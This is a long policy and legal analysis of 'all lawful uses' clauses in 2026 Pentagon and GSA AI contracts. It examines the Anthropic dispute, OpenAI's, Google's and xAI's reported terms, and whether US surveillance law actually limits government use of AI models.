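# Can AI vendors rely on "all lawful uses" clauses? The record of compliance with surveillance law

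## What is an "all lawful uses" clause, and what could it protect a vendor from?

An "all lawful uses" clause is a contract term that lets a government use an AI system for any purpose the law permits. Officials and companies also word it "any lawful use", "all lawful purposes" or "any lawful government purpose". An AI vendor normally sells access under a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the model, and these policies usually prohibit many legal uses. A vendor that signs the clause in its plain form gives up those restrictions for that customer, leaving the law as the outer limit on use.

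In 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or the Department of War in the Trump administration's usage) required companies selling it AI to accept the clause. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, refused to sign unless the contract also prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The companies that signed are relying on surveillance law to keep the government from using their models to surveil Americans. Of the two issues Anthropic raised, only surveillance has a long written record. American agencies have worked under surveillance law since 1978, and judges, inspectors general and the agencies' own lawyers have documented many of the breaches they found.

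### How the clause became a condition of Pentagon business

Anthropic was an established supplier when the dispute began. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* by Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. Claude also ran on classified networks inside software from the defense contractor Palantir. Anthropic maintains that its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

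An AI strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January upset this arrangement (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth ordered his acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That instruction goes beyond contract terms, because vendors also apply their usage policies through refusals trained into a model and filters run around it. Tillipman reads Hegseth's phrase as covering both the contractual and the technical limits.

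Most of the memo concerns speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board therefore seems able to waive internal policies, including some that restrict how the military handles data.

In February the demand conflicted with Anthropic's two exceptions. According to Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat who wrote to Hegseth in March to demand an explanation, he issued an ultimatum on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to comply. If the company refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve the national defense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department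 of War* (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to security and the other treats Claude as essential to it. Anthropic was still in talks, but it complained that the Pentagon's latest draft "made virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

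On 27 February Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation, a legal label that bars a supplier from certain defense work. Warren notes that the government had never before applied it to an American company. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March and on 6 March gave its commanders 180 days to remove the company's tools. Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. In August, Kelley (2026) reported that a California judge had found "unlawful retaliation" (*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the Pentagon, with one judge dissenting (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*; Stanciuc,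 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

OpenAI had negotiated its deal in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon conceded that it was "rushed". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. By 2 March Altman had announced new wording on domestic surveillance. Google reached an agreement in April, and other firms followed in May. The clause may also spread beyond the military. Tillipman writes that by March the General Services Administration had drafted a version for civilian agencies' contracts.

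### Why the Pentagon wants the clause, and why the companies disagree

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called the clause a "simple, commonsense request" in remarks that the news site Common Dreams reproduced. He argued that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardize critical operations and put troops at risk, and said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The practical fear is that a model will refuse a request, or that its vendor will switch it off, in the middle of an operation. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed that danger.

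The case for the clause is partly constitutional. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but nobody elected the management of an AI company. Amodei largely agrees, accepting that military decisions belong to the department and adding that Anthropic never objected to particular operations. A contractual ban on conduct that is already illegal can also look redundant because, as Tillipman observes, the surveillance statutes and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, bind the government regardless of a vendor's contract.

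Amodei's published objection is mainly that the law allows too much, and only in small part that anyone will break it. His example is commercially available information, which agencies buy from data brokers. He writes that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable AI system can combine them into a full picture of a person's life, for millions of people at once. If he is right about the law, an agency could run mass surveillance without violating an "all lawful uses" clause.

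OpenAI accepted the clause and sought protection in how it deploys its models. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment with a "safety stack", the technical controls OpenAI runs around the model, and claims that this setup lets the company verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. But Altman told his staff, in remarks that Tillipman quotes, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that good enough models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Such competition probably explains much of its spread, since a vendor that refuses the clause can lose the business to one that accepts it.

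A vendor faces two risks, and assessing them requires different evidence. First, an agency might conduct surveillance that the law permits but most people would find abusive. The clause offers no protection against this, because it allows every lawful use. Second, an agency might conduct surveillance that the law forbids. Here the clause offers only as much protection as the law does, which depends on how well agencies obey the law and on who notices when they don't.

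### The law behind the word "lawful"

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) is the main US statute on surveillance for foreign intelligence. Its original form, which survives as Title I, works much like a warrant system. The government applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court), which works mostly in secret and hears these applications without the target present. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must show probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power or a foreign power's agent and uses the facility the government wants to monitor.

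Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the government no longer needed an individual court order for each foreigner it targeted abroad. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent the court a certification with the rules they proposed to follow, and the judges reviewed the rules but not the individual targets. With the court's approval, the government could direct American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages for up to a year. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net.

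In a hypothetical case, an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) targets a businessman in Istanbul by his email address. Targeting procedures require the analyst to reasonably believe that the man is abroad and is not a U.S. person, a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and certain U.S. organizations. The man emails his sister, a U.S. citizen in Ohio, and her replies are stored in the database along with his messages. This is called incidental collection, because the government has her messages without having targeted her. Minimization procedures limit how long agencies may keep them and with whom they may share them. If an FBI agent later searches the database for the sister's email address, that search is a query, and querying procedures determine whether the agent may run it. Congress wrote extra restrictions for the FBI because the bureau also enforces criminal law.

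If the analyst ignored signs that the man was living in Chicago, or the agent searched for the sister out of curiosity, that would be a compliance incident. The term covers any breach of the statute, a court order or the approved procedures, whether or not it was intentional. The agent's search generally needs no warrant. Campaigners call this the "backdoor search loophole", a phrase used in a June letter to Congress from a coalition that included the Consumer Federation of America (2026). Whether to require a warrant has dominated the fight over renewing the law.

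Much intelligence work falls outside FISA. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, governs this work, which is mostly collection overseas. No court approves surveillance under the order. The protections for U.S. persons come from guidelines that agency heads issue and the Attorney General approves, so the executive branch both writes and enforces the rules. Purchases of commercial data need no court order either.

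"Lawful" in a vendor's contract covers surveillance under individual court orders, under rules approved yearly, and under the executive's own guidelines, as well as the use of commercially available data. Agencies would probably use a language model mainly to sort, summarize and search data they already hold, so the limits on keeping, sharing and querying data matter most to the vendor. Those limits are mostly set out in procedures, and few people outside the government can see whether agencies follow them.

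### Section 702 has lapsed, but the surveillance continues

Section 702 and the rest of FISA's Title VII were automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, the end date Congress had set, because Congress did not extend them. One bill in the Congressional Record, H.R. 9238, would have moved the deadline to 2 July. The House failed to pass an extension on 11 June, according to *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group.

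Collection continued because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the transition rules keep any existing order, authorization or directive in force until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and congressional aides have stated that the FISA Court approved a one-year authorization in March 2026. The order remains secret, but *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day of collection as 17 March 2027. Until then the court keeps its oversight, and companies must still comply with directives. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that some lawmakers feared providers would challenge the directives in court and withhold data in the meantime, though advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. The government has precedent on its side, since the FISA Court ruled that directives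 issued under an earlier surveillance law stayed in force after that law expired in 2008.

Once the March authorization runs out, the government will generally have to go back to Title I and seek a separate order for each target, showing probable cause each time. A narrow exception lets the Attorney General authorize surveillance for up to a year without a court order, but only on channels that only foreign powers use and where there is no substantial likelihood of picking up a U.S. person's communications. In June the Republican committee chairs Cotton and Grassley asked the administration to draft a new executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap lawfully. Such an order could move some of this surveillance out of a regime where judges review the rules and into one where they do not.

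Congress had not renewed the law by early December 2026. In November, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Republican senator Mike Rounds had described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defense bill before the session ends. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, also want renewal before the new Congress arrives in January. Himes wants it done by then because he expects "a very different 702" if the matter waits. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and long-standing critic of the program, opposes renewal without major reforms and thinks this is his best chance yet to win them.

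Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the limits in a vendor's contract can change after it signs, because the law can change. A company that accepted the clause in February 2026 accepted limits that included Section 702. By the following spring, those limits could include a reformed statute, the old one restored, individual court orders or a new presidential order, and the vendor would have no say in which.

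### Four things "protect" can mean

A company that tells its staff or the public that lawful-use language protects it may mean that the clause prevents unlawful use. The clause permits whatever the law allows and forbids nothing that was not already illegal, so any preventive effect depends on judges, statutes and internal controls. We can judge how strong that effect is by looking at how often agencies exceeded legal limits in the past with all those safeguards in place.

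A more modest claim is that the vendor could detect unlawful use and stop it. To do that, it needs more than the clause, such as usage logs, classifiers that flag suspicious requests, staff with security clearances, or a contractual right to suspend service. OpenAI says it has some of these, but Hegseth's instruction to avoid models with usage constraints discourages such safeguards. Delay is another obstacle. Tillipman describes the government as the first and often the only interpreter of the law at the moment of use, with disputes resolved months or years later. Much of the reporting suggests that these deals are other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts outside the normal procurement rules. If so, a vendor has only the remedies it negotiated.

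A vendor might also want the clause to protect it from lawsuits. Suppose the sister in Ohio learns that a commercial model searched her messages, and she sues its maker. The company would like to answer that it agreed only to lawful uses, but the clause is part of a contract between the company and the government, and she is not a party to it. The statute shields communications providers from liability when they obey a Section 702 directive, and the transition rules preserve that protection for existing directives. An AI company working under an ordinary contract would need a different defense.

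The last kind of protection concerns a vendor's reputation and its freedom to refuse, and the events of 2026 already offer some evidence about it. OpenAI faced a boycott despite its references to the law, and it was revising its terms within days. Anthropic kept its exceptions and gained users, but it lost federal business and ended up in two courts. A vendor that has agreed to every lawful use may have no contractual ground for declining one later, however strongly its employees object, and the public may still blame it for the result.

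## What do the published and leaked agreements say?

A vendor's ability to refuse a use depends on the exact wording of its agreement, but no complete Pentagon AI contract is public. OpenAI has posted a few paragraphs of its agreement, which it selected itself, on its website. The details of Google's terms come from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, and the full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Accounts of Anthropic's terms rely on the company's statements and on commentators with private sources. xAI's classified agreement is almost entirely secret. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the news site had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act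 lawsuit. Only the General Services Administration (GSA), the civilian procurement agency, has published its terms in full.

### OpenAI's wording of 28 February

The published excerpt begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements, and "well-established" safety and oversight protocols. The reference to the law adds no new restriction. The other two conditions could add limits, but the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and the excerpt does not specify whose protocols count as well established. In practice, Pentagon lawyers would be the first to decide what the requirements are and which protocols qualify.

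For intelligence work, any handling of "private information" must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The purpose requirement bars an analyst from looking up a neighbor out of curiosity. The wording leaves open what "private" means, so an agency that has bought phone-location records could argue that information anyone can buy is not private. The executive branch also writes the order and the directives, and can change them without approval from Congress or OpenAI.

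The nearest thing to a red line is a ban on "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Read literally, it covers monitoring that no rule limits. Nearly all American intelligence collection operates under some rule, so an agency that follows its minimization procedures can call its monitoring constrained, however many Americans it covers. The last five words are hard to parse, but the most natural reading is that the ban doesn't apply to monitoring the listed laws allow. On that reading, the sentence adds nothing to the grant. Another sentence bars the system from domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as a police force, "and other applicable law" permit it.

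OpenAI was confident that this wording, the law and its own technical controls together ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. It said that the Pentagon considers such surveillance illegal and that the contract explicitly excludes it. But the excerpt it published that day does not contain the words "domestic surveillance".

OpenAI and the Pentagon may not have agreed about the law. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, told a questioner online that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze commercially available data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* pointed out that the Pentagon had taken the opposite position years earlier, when it told Senator Wyden that its lawyers had approved the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of Americans' location data.

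### The additions of 2 March

After the backlash, OpenAI announced two new sentences in its agreement with the Pentagon. The first provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may intentionally use the system "for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second states that the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

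The words on purchased data are the biggest improvement, because there the contract appears to forbid something the law allows. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, welcomed them as a new restriction. He then played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer to show how to get around them. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the exercise. Carson's imaginary lawyer points out that the clause cites FISA, where "surveillance" concerns acquiring people's communications. Running purchased location records through a model acquires no communications, so he concludes that it isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder for him, but he argues that both imply persistence, so a single question about who in Tulsa went to a mosque and booked a trip to New York would be neither.

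This reading fits the text poorly. The clause expressly extends to the use of purchased data, which would be pointless if analyzing such data could never count as surveillance. FISA also defines "electronic surveillance", a narrower term than the contract's. Still, the Pentagon can act on a weaker reading until somebody with standing objects.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create a wider gap. Tillipman asks whether the ban covers only tasks meant to monitor Americans, or also broader tasks that produce information about particular Americans along the way. If it covers only the first kind, its reach depends on how the Pentagon describes the task, whatever the model produces. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard passed on a related worry from the head of his law firm that intent is harder to prove than recklessness or negligence, so careless surveillance might not break the promise.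 A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card".

Tillipman also finds the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", ambiguous. It could reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already prohibits. The second reading would remove most of the protection against purchased data, since the law permits those purchases. She leans toward reading the phrase as a reference to authorities the Pentagon interprets. "The Department understands" is ambiguous too. Carson suspects it is weaker than "this prohibits", while Howard's lawyer thought it might help in court as evidence of what both sides meant.

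The protections also cover only "U.S. persons and nationals," which leaves out foreign students and temporary workers living in the United States. The word "domestic" may leave out Americans abroad.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies is less well supported than the quoted sentences. OpenAI reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the services without a new agreement, but OpenAI has not quoted any contract language to that effect. Carson doubted that the provision was in the contract, partly because it would prevent the tools from being used for intelligence analysis in the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, argued that a real restriction on the NSA would be in the contract and that only publishing the contract could settle the matter. Even a binding exclusion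 might not cover the intelligence staff of a military command, who are not an "intelligence agency" in the usual sense, or NSA material that other parts of the department receive.

The additions may matter most because they let OpenAI build its system to refuse prohibited uses. According to thezvi, the Pentagon and Anthropic cared so much about the wording because of a belief that, under "all legal use" language, a vendor could not legally engineer its system to refuse lawful requests. A written prohibition gives the vendor a contractual reason to build in such refusals. He was not sure this theory was correct. He also found it hard to reconcile Altman's position that interpreting the law is not OpenAI's job with his position that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them legal.

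### Does the contract freeze the law?

OpenAI also maintains that its contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", so its systems must be used in line with current standards even if the government later changes them. Little in the published text supports this. It ties only one authority to a particular version, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons dated 25 January 2023. The years attached to the surveillance statutes are part of their names, and Executive Order 12333 carries no date. "Applicable laws", the phrase in the March wording, ordinarily means whatever laws apply at the time. According to thezvi, almost every legal opinion on the February text rejected OpenAI's claim, though he could see a case for it on the weapons directive. The unpublished part of the contract could contain a clause that locks in the current standards.

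The repeal of Section 702 shows why it matters whether the contract freezes the law as it stood on 28 February. FISA contained Section 702 on that date, so a frozen standard would include it. The Pentagon still would not be entitled to continue that surveillance after the last authorization expires in March 2027, because the grant covers only lawful purposes and no contract can authorize surveillance that Congress has ended. The Pentagon would have to satisfy both the current law and the old one. The freeze would become valuable if the replacement were looser, for instance a presidential order that let agencies collect the same messages without a court reviewing the rules, because OpenAI could then insist on the February standard.

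Even then, the parties would have to work out what that standard was. Much of Section 702's protection came from procedures that the FISA Court approved each year. The court approved the latest authorization in March, after OpenAI signed, so "today" may refer to procedures that the agencies have since replaced. Rules written for a court-supervised program would also be awkward to apply to one that no court supervises.

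Unless the contract ties its limits to the law as of a set date, they change whenever the law does, including when the president changes Executive Order 12333, one of the contract's governing authorities.

### Google and xAI

Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April to allow its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* confirmed the lawful-use term through its own source. The finer terms come from The Information's report, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. According to that report, the Pentagon "shouldn't" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

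Contract drafters usually write "shall not" to create a duty and "should not" to express an expectation. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that his employer was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The sentence is also ambiguous. If its phrase about human oversight applies to surveillance as well as weapons, mass surveillance with a human in charge would comply. Google's public statement about its commitments has the same word order and the same ambiguity.

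The contract reportedly gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Even if this wording leaves Google a veto over unlawful decisions, the government would normally decide which decisions are unlawful. Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own. If both accounts are accurate, Google gave up the technical control on which OpenAI bases much of its case.

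Fortune (2026) lists xAI, along with OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, among the companies that agreed to terms similar to Google's. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) notes that xAI already had a classified agreement by late April. These reports describe no surveillance exception in xAI's terms. Altman's prediction that a competitor would do "whatever you want" is a rival's guess about xAI's attitude, not evidence of what its contract contains.

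### Anthropic

According to thezvi, Anthropic's 2025 agreement had no "all lawful uses" clause and explicitly prohibited domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the decision to kill. He had not seen the text and relied on public and private sources. Anthropic makes the somewhat weaker claim that these uses were never part of its Pentagon contracts. A contract that leaves a use out of its scope gives a vendor less to enforce than one that prohibits it. "Domestic mass surveillance" has no standard meaning in American law, so an explicit prohibition would still have needed to define it.

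In the February talks, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the words "as appropriate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a draft in which the department promised human oversight and the ability to disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw a loophole, since the Pentagon could decide that disabling the system was inappropriate. By the end, thezvi reports, Anthropic had offered to let the Pentagon use Claude on FISA material, provided that Claude did not have to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. The Pentagon would give up most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on that analysis.

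If thezvi's sources are right, the talks failed over the practice that Amodei had singled out in public, so it is strange that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's sentence on purchased data within days. Charlie Bullock, one of the lawyers whose reactions thezvi collected, was openly confused by this. One explanation is that the Pentagon reads OpenAI's sentence as narrowly as Carson fears. Another, based on Tillipman's comparison of the two companies, is that Anthropic reportedly wanted the power to enforce its prohibitions, while OpenAI defined its limits by laws that the government interprets. The second seems more likely, given how strongly the Pentagon objected to a company making operational decisions, but both could be true.

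### What The Intercept obtained

The papers cover the prototype agreements that the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in July 2025, and later amendments to them. All four companies agreed to refine their models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Anthropic therefore accepted intelligence work from the beginning, which fits its position that it objected only to particular uses.

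Only one of the released documents, OpenAI's of 27 February, concerns deployment on classified networks. It provides for company engineers to work alongside troops, including in combatant commands, which run military operations in a region or a specialized field. The government completely blacked out a section titled "System Oversight", which could contain the rights over the safety stack that OpenAI advertises, or rights for the Pentagon to override it. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google documents, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' classified agreements, so this is weak evidence that those agreements lack one.

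The most disputed passage comes from an earlier OpenAI amendment, labeled P00003. It commits OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the document containing the phrase was a Pentagon draft and that OpenAI had rejected the language before signing.

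The government's account changed several times. The news site had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days afterward, the lawyer said that the document was not final and that the correct one would follow. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, then said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, a narrower denial than OpenAI's. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

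OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since agencies do release the wrong version of a document, and nobody has produced a signed page containing the phrase. But OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse, around the time of Hegseth's instruction to avoid usage constraints. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, takes the phrase to mean few or no safeguards. The phrase could also have a more innocent purpose, because a model trained for the public may refuse ordinary military questions about weapons.

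### GSA's civilian clause

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, went further in print than anything known from the Pentagon. It gave the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the life of the contract. It also barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though it did not require the vendor to retrain the model. As written, the draft would have required a vendor to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but it left unclear whether refusals trained into the model were allowed. The parties to a particular order could renegotiate the license.

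Industry objected, and in June GSA removed both provisions. The new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

GSA issued the final clause around the end of September as a deviation from its regulations, which let it take effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory on 19 October. The main changes from the June draft listed in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) do not include a return of the "any lawful" license or the ban on refusals. The government can still suspend use of a model at any time, and the clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, as the law firm Wiley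 noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. So a vendor's ban on surveillance would survive only where it did not conflict with the clause. In reactions collected in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), a Center for Democracy & Technology analyst feared that officials could pressure vendors through the clause's loosely worded duty to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director worried about the vagueness of the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

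GSA dropped the "any lawful" license from its draft after the first round of public comment. The clause became standard at the Pentagon, which negotiated with each company in private.

### One request under each agreement

In the example of the businessman in Istanbul, an analyst at a combatant command lawfully holds his intercepted messages and those of several other foreign targets. Sixty Americans appear in the messages, including the businessman's sister in Ohio. The analyst records a foreign intelligence purpose, which is to find out who might be helping the targets, and asks a model to profile each American's work, relatives, travel and political ties.

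OpenAI's February wording probably allows the profiles. The analyst has a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and the rules on handling intercepts constrain the work. If those rules permit the profiles, nothing else in the text forbids them.

The March additions make it much more doubtful that the request is allowed. Profiling sixty named Americans looks deliberate, and OpenAI could reasonably call it surveillance. The Pentagon could answer that the collection was incidental, that the analyst acquired nothing new, and that a single set of profiles is neither tracking nor monitoring. The analyst could also avoid the argument by asking instead for a map of the businessman's contacts. The model might then produce nearly the same profiles as a by-product, and the word "intentionally" would protect the Pentagon. If the analyst worked at the NSA, the request would be prohibited, provided the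 exclusion is binding.

Google's reported terms would almost certainly allow the request. Surveillance of sixty people would hardly count as "mass" surveillance, and the analyst provides human oversight. If Gemini refused, the government could ask Google to adjust the filter. For xAI, the only known test is whether the request is lawful.

If an FBI agent instead made a similar request with a model bought through GSA, the March draft would have barred the vendor from refusing on policy grounds. Under the narrower license that replaced it in June, the question would be whether the FBI's order covers intelligence analysis.

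Anthropic's 2025 terms would have barred profiling every American in the database, but it is less clear that they barred profiling sixty. Its last offer in February, as thezvi describes it, might have permitted this request, because Anthropic was then willing to allow work on FISA material. But the offer would have barred the analyst's likely next step, matching large numbers of Americans in the intercepts against purchased location and browsing records.

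## Who decides what surveillance is lawful?

In each version of the analyst's request, government lawyers are the first to decide whether profiling sixty Americans is lawful. An analyst with doubts asks the agency's own counsel. Counsel can take a hard question to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. Surveillance under FISA also needs approval from the FISA Court, whose rulings are mostly secret. An ordinary court considers the question only if somebody sues and can show that the surveillance affected them, or if prosecutors use the results in a criminal case. That can take more than a decade, and agencies act on the government's interpretation of the law in the meantime.

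### What the law already allows

Much of what the public would call surveillance of Americans is lawful without any inventive reading of the law. Appeals courts have upheld incidental collection. In *United States v. Agron Hasbajrami* (2019), for example, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that if the government lawfully collects a foreigner's emails without a warrant, it may keep collecting them after it learns that some of his correspondents are Americans. It may do so even if it would have needed a warrant to target those Americans directly. In the Istanbul example, the NSA may therefore store the Ohio sister's replies although no judge has considered her case.

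Executive Order 12333 allows more, since no judge reviews even the general rules. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, gives the example of a tap on an undersea cable. An agency looking for al-Qaeda messages may capture data on millions of Americans along the way, keep it, and search it later for a particular person. According to the post, officials use the word "collecting" only for the later search, so an agency can store records on millions of people and deny that it has collected them.

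In 2013, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told Senator Wyden that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans. Months later, as The Intercept (2026) recounts, Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the agency's phone-records program. Clapper first defended his answer by defining collection narrowly, comparing it to taking a book off the shelf and reading it. He later told the Senate that the answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had not had the phone records in mind, so it may have resulted as much from a lapse as from a narrow definition.

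The rules on location data look stricter. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over a robbery suspect's phone-location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of such records is a Fourth Amendment search, which generally requires a warrant. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the scene. The majority rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. It also rejected the argument that people give up their privacy in location data by letting a company store it.

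Agencies read these decisions as limits on forcing companies to produce records. On this reading, an agency that buys records from a data broker doesn't need a warrant because it hasn't forced anyone to produce them, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains. Tokson (2024) found in *Government Purchases of Private Data* that most of the government bodies that had considered the question took this view, while some concluded that the Fourth Amendment does cover purchases. Neither Supreme Court case involved a sale, and Criminal Legal News notes that courts have not directly decided the issue.

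The agencies' best argument is that anyone, including advertisers and foreign governments, can buy the same records, so officials should not need a judge's permission to buy them. The objection is that both rulings depend on what a phone's owner reasonably expects to keep private, and a broker's willingness to sell does not change those expectations. In *Chatrie* the Court reasoned that people who use ordinary phone services have not shared their movements in a way that lets companies pass that information freely to the government. The agencies' position looks weaker after that decision, but they still hold it, and an agency that acts on it can call its purchases lawful.

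Commercial data now includes sensitive information on nearly everyone, according to a panel of senior advisers whose report the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declassified in June 2023. Agencies could once have obtained such information, if at all, only by targeting a particular person. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, lists the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the tax authority among the reported buyers of location data. The FBI has confirmed to the Senate that it is buying such data again, according to Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data*. Inspectors general have audited how some agencies used the data they bought.

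NSA director Paul Nakasone confirmed to Wyden in December 2023 that the agency buys records of internet connections, including connections entirely inside the United States, but not their contents. The newsletter This Week in Security describes the purchases as web browsing histories, which is a slight overstatement. The records show which computers connected and when, which often reveals the sites a person visited. Nakasone also wrote that the NSA does not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

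Other parts of the Pentagon have bought location data. Just Security cites press reports that Special Operations Command bought data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database that gains over 100 billion internet records a day, some including the contents of messages. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance, so its assurance that the law already forbids mass surveillance does not cover them. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up.

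### AI raises the stakes without changing the law

These rules mostly concern how an agency gets data and who may see it, and rarely depend on how fast the agency can read it. An agency that may lawfully hold a billion location records may generally analyze them with a spreadsheet or a language model. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology agrees with Amodei on this point. He told Nolan (2026), for *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, that current law does not restrict AI analysis of purchased data.

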